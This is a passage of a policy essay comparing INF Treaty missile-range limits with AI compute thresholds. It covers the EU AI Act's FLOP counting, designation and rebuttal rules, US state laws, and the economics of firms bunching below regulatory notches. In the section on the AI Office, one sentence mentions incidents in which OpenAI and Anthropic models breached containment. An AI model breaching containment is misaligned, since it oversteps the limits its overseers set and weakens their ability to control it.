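Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, turned that remark into a public threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Baker Fails to Sway Bonn in Wake of Gorbachev's New Weapons Cuts* reported that he had arrived in Bonn on 12 May. He warned that if NATO modernised its nuclear weapons, Moscow would have to stop destroying its Okas or develop other weapons. The treaty gave each side 18 months from its entry into force, until 1 December 1989, to eliminate missiles of this class, so Moscow would have had to break the treaty to keep the Okas any longer. According to Chekov, the Bush administration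 regarded the warning as a "hollow threat".

Some Russian experts have since claimed that the Soviet Union gave up the Oka in exchange for the United States dropping FOTL, but the evidence points against such a trade. FOTL's planned range put it outside the treaty, and Ridgway, speaking directly to Gorbachev, denied that any such bargain existed. Seventeen months after the signing, Gorbachev was complaining that the Americans were going ahead with FOTL. The timing does make a trade look plausible, because NATO put off its decision on deploying FOTL about two weeks after Shevardnadze spoke and the United States cancelled the missile a year later.

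Chekov, otherwise critical of the treaty, also rejects the story of a trade. He attributes NATO's postponement to the troop cuts Gorbachev announced in December 1988, which allowed the West German government to take a harder line with Washington. He thinks the upheaval in Eastern Europe would have ended FOTL even if the Soviet Union had kept every Oka, and he notes that Akhromeyev thought so too. This agrees with Larsen's account of how the programme lost support in Bonn and Congress. Gorbachev may sincerely have believed that Shultz had promised him something in April 1987, but the Soviet record shows only that he said so two years later.

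### Russia's 9M729

The United States left the treaty over the 9M729. The fuel rule applied to this missile because it was a ground-launched cruise missile. The two governments again gave ranges on opposite sides of 500 km. In November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile launcher system. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had covered "less than 480 km".

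The US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, gave the American account the same month in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed ships and aircraft to carry cruise missiles of any range, and Article VII allowed these missiles to be tested on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Coats said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, as if it were a missile for ships or aircraft, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Either series of tests would have looked lawful by itself, but together they produced a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

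American officials took years to detect this. They knew by 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile, but Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that they had learned only later in the tests that it was ground-launched.

Ryabkov's figure of 480 km is weak evidence under the fuel rule, because a flight of that length proves that the missile can go at least that far, and only Russia knew how much fuel was left. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was longer than an earlier model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

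The American case is also incomplete, because Washington never published the flight data and outsiders have had to rely on officials' descriptions of it. But U.S. officials gave specifics about how Russia had run the tests, and Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. If he was right, Russia designed the 9M729 to exceed the limit and kept only some of its test flights short, rather than designing the missile to fit under the limit.

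### The RS-26 and the upper limit

Missiles with a range above 5,500 km also fell outside the ban, because they counted as intercontinental missiles, which other treaties limited but did not forbid. Maynard Glitman, the chief US negotiator, told American senators in 1988 that a ballistic missile tested just once beyond 5,500 km would be outside the INF Treaty, even if it flew shorter distances in many later tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department then qualified his answer in a letter, saying that the missile might still count as a banned type if the long test used a different configuration, such as a single warhead instead of several. The letter did not indicate whether Moscow accepted this reading.

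Russia raised this problem by testing its RS-26 missile on both sides of the treaty's 5,500 km upper limit. The first test, in September 2011, failed. The missile flew about 5,800 km in May 2012, but only 2,050 km in October 2012 and June 2013, well inside the banned range. It reportedly carried one warhead in the first three tests and a "new combat payload", possibly several warheads, in the fourth.

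Under Glitman's reading, the RS-26 was lawful because it had made one long flight. The State Department's qualification leaves it unclear whether the version flown in the fourth test was lawful. Some analysts thought Russia wanted a missile for targets at intermediate range and had flown it more than 5,500 km once so that it would count as intercontinental. Others pointed out that the two shorter flights ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tests missile defence radars, and that Russia had fired older intercontinental missiles there for the same purpose. The United States never charged that the RS-26 violated the treaty, and in its 2018 compliance report it called the missile an ICBM.

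### The Precision Strike Missile before and after 2019

The US Army's Precision Strike Missile comes closer than these cases to showing what a designer would have built without the limit, because the treaty ended while two companies were still developing it. The Army began the programme in March 2017 to replace ATACMS, a 300 km missile once considered for FOTL. According to Hughes, in *US Army set to lift range ceiling on PrSM*, the requirements document set an objective range of 60 to 499 km, and the upper figure was the most the treaty allowed. The West German plans of 1988 had stopped at 495 km for the same reason.

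In July 2019, weeks before the American withdrawal, the Army was already looking for places to test the missile beyond 499 km. Roque's *US Army ready to extend PrSM range, delays flight testing* reported that the companies would probably need only software changes to extend the range initially. In October, Brigadier General John Rafferty, who ran the Army's long-range missile work, said that the baseline missile could probably reach 550 km and that later versions might reach 700 to 750 km (Defense News, *How far will the Army's precision strike missile fly*, 2019). By the flat-Earth formula, going from 499 to 550 km takes about 5 percent more speed.

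Rafferty's 550 km figure came from the companies' data before either had flown its missile, and the public evidence from later flights is limited. In October 2021 the Army fired a Lockheed Martin missile over the Pacific to find its maximum range. The Army lost the missile's signal at 499.2 km, according to Breaking Defense's *Army lost telemetry tracking data with its Precision Strike Missile at 499km*. General Mike Murray was confident that the missile had gone farther, but the Army did not disclose a distance.

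The official figures for the first version have also changed less than one might expect. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, gives the missile's threshold range, the minimum the Army will accept, as 400 km. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*, from October 2025, gives the range as "exceeding 400 kilometers", and Lockheed Martin advertises 499 km or more. These are minimums, and armies have reasons to understate what their missiles can do. Still, the Army did not redesign the first version around a much longer range once it was free to do so. It had promised to field the missile quickly, and it wanted each launch pod on its existing vehicles to hold two. "We're not willing to sacrifice to get this extended range," Rafferty said.

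The limit's importance also depended on where the Army expected to fight. Colonel Rory Crooks, who later held Rafferty's job, said in 2022 that a 499 km range would cover almost all the targets the Army wanted to hit in Europe, but that the distances in the Pacific required more range. The Army had not yet settled on a new requirement, according to Army Times' *Army weighs options on extending range of Precision Strike Missile* (2022).

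The later versions have moved much further from the old limit. Janes (2021) reported that Army budget papers of 2021 gave them a range of 650 km. The Army now plans for the fourth version, Increment 4, to fly more than 1,000 km from its HIMARS launcher truck. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army selects five companies for PrSM development* that the Army signed agreements on 29 September 2026 with Anduril, Castelion, Lockheed Martin, Mach Industries and RTX to build prototypes. The companies will compete in test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years.

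The United States also used the missile in combat for the first time in 2026, against Iran. Russia's foreign ministry had pointed out in August 2025 that the old treaty would have banned the trucks that fire the missile as well as the missile itself (Liang, 2026, *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran*). ATACMS uses the same launchers, so a test at 500 km could have brought the Army's existing rocket artillery under the ban along with the new missile.

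The limit constrained every version of the missile, but some more than others. If Rafferty's estimate was right, it reduced the first missile's range by about 50 km, or a tenth, which the Army could recover largely through software. It banned a 1,000 km missile outright. Even so, the Army did not get such a missile quickly once the treaty ended, and its growing concern with China would have pushed it towards longer ranges anyway. Increment 4 also has to fit the old launcher, so it needs a different engine to fly farther without taking up more space. Lockheed Martin's design uses a booster rocket followed by a ramjet, which takes in oxygen from the air instead of carrying it. In June 2026, nearly seven years after the treaty lapsed, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that the switch from rocket to ramjet had worked in a ground test.

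## How AI rules count compute and parameters, and how they reach models below the line

Under the INF Treaty, a single test flight tracked by the other side could establish a ballistic missile's range. AI laws have no equivalent. Developers calculate their own models' training compute, and close to a threshold the counting method can determine whether a model is above or below it.

### Two ways to estimate one training run

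The usual method estimates training compute from the model's design, using the rule of thumb 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 16.5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.65 × 10^13 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1 percent below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training on another 170 billion tokens, about 1 percent more data, would put the model over the threshold.

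The other method starts from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either approach and give this formula for the second:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the average share of their peak rate that the chips achieve. It falls below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another. The guidelines put the peak rate of the H100, a widely used training chip, at 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running for 29 days at 40 percent utilisation perform 9.9 × 10^24 operations, so this could be the same training run, with its compute calculated from the hardware.

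The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. At 40.4 percent, the total would exceed 10^25. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples, which would give 1.24 × 10^25 for the same chips and number of days.

Such an assumption can be badly wrong. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the first formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times the highest count the Commission gives for any other model on its list. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak rate or spent much of their time on work the first formula does not include.

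Every training run includes some work that the formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves out. The formula ignores most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. For a 100-billion-parameter model of ordinary proportions trained on passages of 8,000 tokens, it adds about 7 percent. Chips also do some calculations twice, because storing every intermediate result takes so much memory that developers often discard results and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass (running the token through the model), they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

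| How someone might count the invented run | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus attention over passages of 8,000 tokens | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Chips and days, with an assumed utilisation of 50 percent | 1.24 × 10^25 |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens, plus a repeated forward pass | 1.32 × 10^25 |

The Commission's guidelines settle two of these questions. Providers need not count calculations that they repeat to save memory, and they must count all operations equally, whatever the numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knew the number of chips and the hours but not the precision could misestimate the total compute by a factor of two.

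For the rest, a provider may use any method as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. An estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 could then mean a true total anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25. To keep the whole range below the threshold, a provider would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission allows the margin because providers often have to estimate before training ends, and it expects them to record their assumptions. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and Article 51 of the AI Act, which sets the threshold, has no margin of error.

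In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford acknowledged that there was no standard way to measure training compute. They did not think the details critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals a little over two months of growth. A regulator looking for the most advanced models can tolerate that error, but for a developer aiming at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method of measurement determines whether the duties apply.

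### What goes into the total

The rules also have to specify which operations count as training. The AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, describe a cumulative total that includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long main training run on a broad body of data. From the recitals, the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower tier's 10^23 figure, however, it counts only compute that directly changed the parameters, so one model can have two different totals under the same law.

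| Computation | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges or reuses | Yes |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the researchers learned | No |
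| Training a larger "parent" model that teaches this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial tests | No |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Heim and Koessler opposed counting the compute used for either. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training only, that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring it, and that it adds little compute. They estimated that it usually adds around 1 percent of pre-training compute, and the largest addition they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14 percent.

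For the invented model, 1 percent more compute would bring the total to 9.999 × 10^24, just short of the threshold, and 14 percent more would bring it to 1.13 × 10^25, above it. Heim and Koessler were also writing before developers began to use much more compute on reinforcement learning for models that reason at length. If the law didn't count that compute, a developer could end pre-training at 9.9 × 10^24 and then do as much further training as it liked. Heim and Koessler say that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

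Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what it takes to train on one. Suppose the developer had another model of 100 billion parameters write 1 trillion tokens, then kept the best tenth for the training set. Under the guidelines, the discarded tokens count too, because the developer had to generate them to make the selection. Generating all 1 trillion tokens adds 2 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The same principle would seem to cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, although the guidelines do not discuss them.

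Public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. As worded, the exemption depends on whether the data is publicly accessible, not on who generated it. So a provider could apparently subtract those 2 × 10^23 operations from its total by publishing the trillion tokens, if it was willing to let competitors use them.

A discarded training run does not count toward a new model's total if the model inherits nothing from it, even if the developer learned from it. A developer could abandon a run after 3 × 10^24 operations, start again with a better method and leave the first run out of the total. If it started the new run from the old weights, it would have to count both. Compute is also added together when models are merged. If a developer averages two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, so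 a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in parts and then joining them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often on text the larger one generated, leaves more room to stay below the threshold. The guidelines count the operations used to generate that text, if it is private, but not those used to train the larger model. The threshold would apply separately to the larger model once its developer placed it on the EU market, which can include using it for internal processes essential to a product. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version instead follows California on which models the law covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*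 reports, and California's definition does not mention distillation.

That definition counts reinforcement learning along with fine-tuning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but it gives no formula or margin of error, and no rule for synthetic data, merged weights or repeated calculations. A developer close to 10^26 has to decide for itself how to treat them, and California's attorney general, who enforces the law, may disagree.

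### When another company changes the model

The EU guidelines treat everything a provider does to its model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life. Compute used for updates therefore adds to the model's total, even after release, as does compute used by a contractor on the provider's behalf. A different company that modifies the model independently becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional, and most companies that fine-tune a model will use far less.

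The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed figure would have covered modest changes to large models but missed drastic changes to small ones.

A third of the invented model's training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If a second company trains the model further with 4 × 10^24 operations, that company becomes a provider, with documentation and copyright duties limited to its own changes. Because it built on existing weights, the modified model's cumulative total would appear to be 1.39 × 10^25 operations, enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

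If the second company uses only 2 × 10^24 operations, the modified model has taken 1.19 × 10^25 in total, which is above the threshold. But the second company has used less than one third of the original model's training compute, so it does not count as the provider, and the first company's own model remains at 9.9 × 10^24. On the figures alone, neither company has to notify the Commission. However, the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could find that a modification below one third had done so.

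If a company that modifies a model neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original, the test changes to a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 for changes to a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for changes to any other general-purpose model. The invented model is just under the upper threshold, so the second company's limit would be a hundred times lower if it didn't know the original compute. It would therefore have good reason to ask the first company for its total.

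California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by fine-tuning another covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no such figure and applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. That wording leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model has trained one.

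### Why parameter counts make a weaker trigger

Parameters are easier to count than operations, and anyone who can download a model can check the number. But they measure only one of the two quantities that determine training compute. The European Commission estimated the compute behind eight unnamed models to justify its 10^23 figure, and the largest of them had used the least. Four of the language models show the pattern:

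| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

A rule for models with at least 1 billion parameters would cover the first model but miss the last, although the last took nearly twice as much compute to train. The 10^23 compute threshold covers the last model but misses the first.

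This also makes a limit on size easy to design around. A developer that wanted to stay below 100 billion parameters could train a 50-billion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens and use the same 9.9 × 10^24 operations. It might prefer the smaller model anyway, since it would cost less to run for each user.

A second difficulty is that a model can have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. The model needs memory for all its parameters but processes each token with only some of them, called the active parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active would need 4.95 × 10^24 operations to train on 16.5 trillion tokens. That is half as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example,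 although the new model has ten times as many parameters in total. Someone who mistakenly used the total in the formula would get 9.9 × 10^25, twenty times too high.

The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, its general method is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Since a pass through a mixture-of-experts model skips most of the experts, the compute count depends on the active parameters.

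The law still uses parameter counts. A recital of the AI Act says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality. The Commission turned that into the 10^23 threshold, which a 1-billion-parameter model reaches after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The parameter count is also a criterion for designating a model as a systemic risk, and the Commission wants providers to report it when they argue that their models pose no such risk. The American state laws have no parameter test for frontier models, and the federal phrase "at least tens of billions of parameters" disappeared when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

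### Designation below the threshold

A model can fall into the EU's upper tier without reaching 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that figure only creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the legal test. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could in principle meet it, and better training methods make that more likely over time.

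But its provider does not have to report it. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers must notify it only about models that pass the compute threshold and heavily modified versions of models already in the upper tier. For other models, the Commission has to act first, by designating the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists.

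Besides parameters and compute, Annex XIII of the Act tells the European Commission to consider the size and quality of the training data, the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, and its reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission added that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A developer can keep its training compute to 9.9 × 10^24, but it can hardly limit all the other factors and still sell a competitive product.

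Under the automatic presumption, the upper tier's duties apply to a model as soon as it passes 10^25, but they apply to a designated model only from the day the Commission informs its provider. A provider that stays below the threshold therefore gains at least the time the Commission needs to notice the model, assess it and decide. After designation, the provider must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and it must then give new and detailed reasons.

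The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025 but does not appear to have done so by late 2026. The scientists on the panel took up their posts only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes their work and mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act, but no designation or qualified alert. The subject was also a low priority at the start of the year, as an internal Commission note listed the systemic-risk criteria among its "de-prioritised" items, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

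The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has used a milder power, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The scientific panel has since contributed questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment. The Office can also send requests to providers in the lower tier, so it could ask a developer that reported 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP how it arrived at the figure. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

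### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Notification is often due before training begins. Developers reserve chips and plan data months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still track the actual figure during training and for the rest of the model's life. For the invented model, a late decision to add 1 percent more data would start the two-week notification period.

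The notification has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date the model passed the threshold.

A provider that notifies may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proving, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

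The rebuttal procedure makes the threshold less abrupt for models just above it. In judging a rebuttal, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 would have a better case than one at 10^26. Either provider would still have to notify the Commission, carry out the duties in the meantime and persuade the Commission to accept the rebuttal, while a provider at 9.9 × 10^24 has to do none of this.

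### Changing the figures

The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, so designers who aim just below it run the risk that it will move. Because the compute total is cumulative and a model's life continues after release, an older model could then end up above the threshold.

So far, though, most of the pressure has been to raise the figure. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, the internal note that LexisNexis described listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but there is no sign that the Commission has amended the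 figure since.

A higher threshold would exempt models that now carry the upper tier's duties. At 10^26, the invented model could use ten times as much compute before the presumption applied. A lower threshold would cover more of the models designed to stay just below the present figure, but it would also bring in many others, from smaller companies as well as large ones. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous. It might need to rise if experience shows that models above it pose little risk, or because cheaper computing brings in developers who can less easily afford the duties.

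California's yearly review of its definitions is slower, because only the legislature can adopt the changes the Department of Technology recommends. The first recommendations are due by January 2027, so the review had not affected any model by early December 2026.

### Revenue tests

The American laws' revenue test, already in use in California, does not extend coverage to models below 10^26 operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer if it has no model above 10^26 operations.

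The test gives large companies the most to gain from staying below the compute figure. A small company that goes over has only the lighter duties, so it gains little by staying below. A large company would also avoid the fuller duties, provided it kept all its models below 10^26.

Revenue is also harder than compute to adjust through model design. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company cannot escape it by training the model in a small subsidiary. According to MultiState, New York's legislators originally combined the 10^26 figure with a requirement that the model's compute cost more than $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final law instead uses revenue to identify large developers. Under the cost test, a developer could have stayed below $100 million by finding cheaper chips or a more economical design, even for a model well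 above 10^26 operations.

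## When it pays a developer to stop short of a threshold

A developer can avoid the duties above a compute threshold by staying just under it, as critics pointed out before the EU's threshold took effect. How many developers would do this depends on what the duties cost and how much a developer gives up by training with less compute.

### The prediction and the reply

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, made an early and detailed version of the prediction in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). It warned policymakers that developers might "game" a threshold by holding down training compute where they could and improving the model in other ways. A developer might also limit the biological data in its training set to avoid the stricter threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models.

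Cohere had an interest here, since the duties would apply to it if one of its models crossed a threshold. It described gaming as a possible consequence and named no company that had done it. It also conceded that thresholds had some merit.

Scholars have made the same prediction. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote in 2024 that the EU threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under" it without necessarily making them less dangerous. The paper adds that several techniques for reducing training compute could work as legal loopholes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that developers who reuse existing models might stay below the thresholds.

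Heim and Koessler reply that developers can't easily cut compute to stay under a threshold, because with a given design and training method, a model trained on less compute will generally be less capable. A developer that stops short therefore ends up with a weaker product. That product is usually less dangerous too, so leaving it outside the law adds little risk. They think other measures would be easier to game. For instance, a developer could lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. This is a problem for one of Cohere's own proposals, to replace fixed compute thresholds with a model's rank on regularly updated benchmarks.

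Heim and Koessler also want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine what safeguards it needs. The EU already regulates online platforms this way. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the systemic risks they pose. Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is a crude measure of risk, the duties that depend on it alone should be relatively cheap to meet. Developers would then also have less reason to avoid them.

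*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* largely agrees that developers of the most advanced models cannot easily cut compute, but it says companies might find "creative ways" to count it. It also notes that developers can plan a model with the law in mind.

The reply is convincing for a developer that wants to use ten times the threshold amount of compute, but much weaker for one that wants to use 5 percent more, because such a small cut would hardly affect the model.

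### Notches and bunching

In economics, a notch is a point where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in cost. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes it from a kink, where only the rate changes. An ordinary income tax bracket creates a kink, because the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's lower limit. A flat fee of $1,000 on everyone who earns more than $50,000 would create a notch. Someone earning $50,500 would keep less than someone earning $50,000, and would have to earn more than $51,000 to come out ahead.

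Nobody who understood the fee and could freely adjust their income would choose to earn between $50,000 and $51,000. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, a study with evidence from Pakistan, therefore uses the people who remain in such a range to measure "frictions", the obstacles that stop people from responding. Without these frictions, the excess of people below the notch would be larger.

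Economists detect bunching by sorting people, firms or products into narrow bands and counting how many fall into each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and use it to estimate how many cases those bands would have held without the rule. If the curve gives an estimate of 20 cases just below the threshold and there are 35, the excess is 15. A matching shortage just above the threshold makes it more likely that the rule caused the excess. The method needs many cases, and it can mislead if something else changes at the same threshold.

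### Cars and fuel economy

American fuel-economy rules offer a well-measured example of companies adjusting a product to suit a threshold. The Gas Guzzler Tax applies to cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, so a difference of 0.1 miles per gallon adds $900.

In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found a statistically significant excess of cars just on the lower-tax side of these steps. Models that sold in larger numbers were more likely to be there, as expected if manufacturers weighed the cost of a design change against the tax saved on every car. Manipulation was also greater where the tax step was larger.

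Canada provided a further test in March 2007, when it introduced taxes and rebates with similar steps. This reportedly surprised carmakers. They had already designed and tested their 2007 models but could still change the 2008 and 2009 ones. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers modified vehicles close to a step.

Manufacturers also responded to a threshold that carried no tax. Labels on new American cars show fuel economy in whole numbers, so 29.50 miles per gallon appears as 30 and 29.49 as 29. Sallee and Slemrod found that manufacturers adjusted cars to get the higher number, presumably because buyers cared about it.

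Some notches have produced new kinds of product. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, so manufacturers created a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Britain based its annual vehicle tax on engine size until 2001, and Sallee and Slemrod think this may explain why so many cars there had engines of 1,399 cubic centimetres.

### French firms with 49 employees

Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records from 1995 to 2007. They found an unusually high number of firms with about 46 to 49 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. American firms showed no such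 pattern.

They also found fewer firms than expected at all sizes well above 50. A one-off cost would have produced only the excess below the threshold and a gap just above it. They took the wider shortage as a sign that the duties also made each additional worker more expensive, and estimated that this was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

But firms reported the employee numbers in those tax records themselves. *Do French companies under-report their workforce* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate, and the excess at 49 disappeared. The share of firms reporting fewer workers than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Whether a firm had a works council also depended on the number it declared, and the share with one jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent once that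 number exceeded 49.

The two studies disagree in part. Garicano and colleagues had also found a drop at 50 in payroll data, though a less clear one, and similar estimates of the cost. Their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms, so it could hold even if most of the excess at 49 came from false reporting. But that excess is poor evidence that many firms stopped hiring at 49.

The same problem could arise with AI models. Developers calculate their own training compute, and the EU accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent. A cluster of reported totals just below 10^25 FLOP might mean that developers trained smaller models, or only that they chose a favourable way of counting compute. Fuel economy is harder to misreport, because it comes from a standard laboratory test that measures a car's exhaust gases.

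### A simple model of the decision

Simple algebra shows which developers would gain by stopping at a threshold. Suppose a model trained with C operations is worth A·ln(C) to its developer, where ln is the natural logarithm and A is a constant. Each doubling of compute then adds the same value. Training costs c per operation, or c·C in total.

Without any rule, the developer adds compute until the value of one more operation, A/C, has fallen to its cost, c. It therefore prefers a run of A/c operations. Call this r times the threshold T, so that A = c·r·T. Now suppose that a model above T brings a single lump of compliance costs, K. The developer can stop at the threshold or train the run it prefers and pay K:

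profit from stopping = A·ln(T) − c·T

profit from going ahead = A·ln(r·T) − c·r·T − K.

Substituting c·r·T for A and rearranging shows that stopping is more profitable when

r·ln(r) − r + 1 < K/(c·T).

The left side is the profit the developer loses by stopping, as a fraction of what a run at the threshold costs. The right side is the compliance cost as a fraction of the same amount. If a run at the threshold costs $20 million, an illustrative figure, the loss grows like this:

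| Preferred run, as a multiple of the threshold | Profit lost by stopping at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | about $25,000 |
| 1.1 | about $97,000 |
| 1.2 | about $380,000 |
| 1.5 | about $2.2 million |
| 2 | about $7.7 million |
| 10 | about $280 million |

A developer loses very little by making the first cuts, because the last operations in its preferred run are worth barely more than they cost. If compliance costs $2 million, stopping short of the threshold is worthwhile for any developer whose preferred run is up to about 1.48 times the threshold. A developer at the top of that range would cut its training compute by about a third. If compliance costs $200,000, the range extends only to about 1.14 times the threshold. A tenfold increase in compliance costs therefore makes the range only a little more than three times as wide.

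### Training costs and compliance costs

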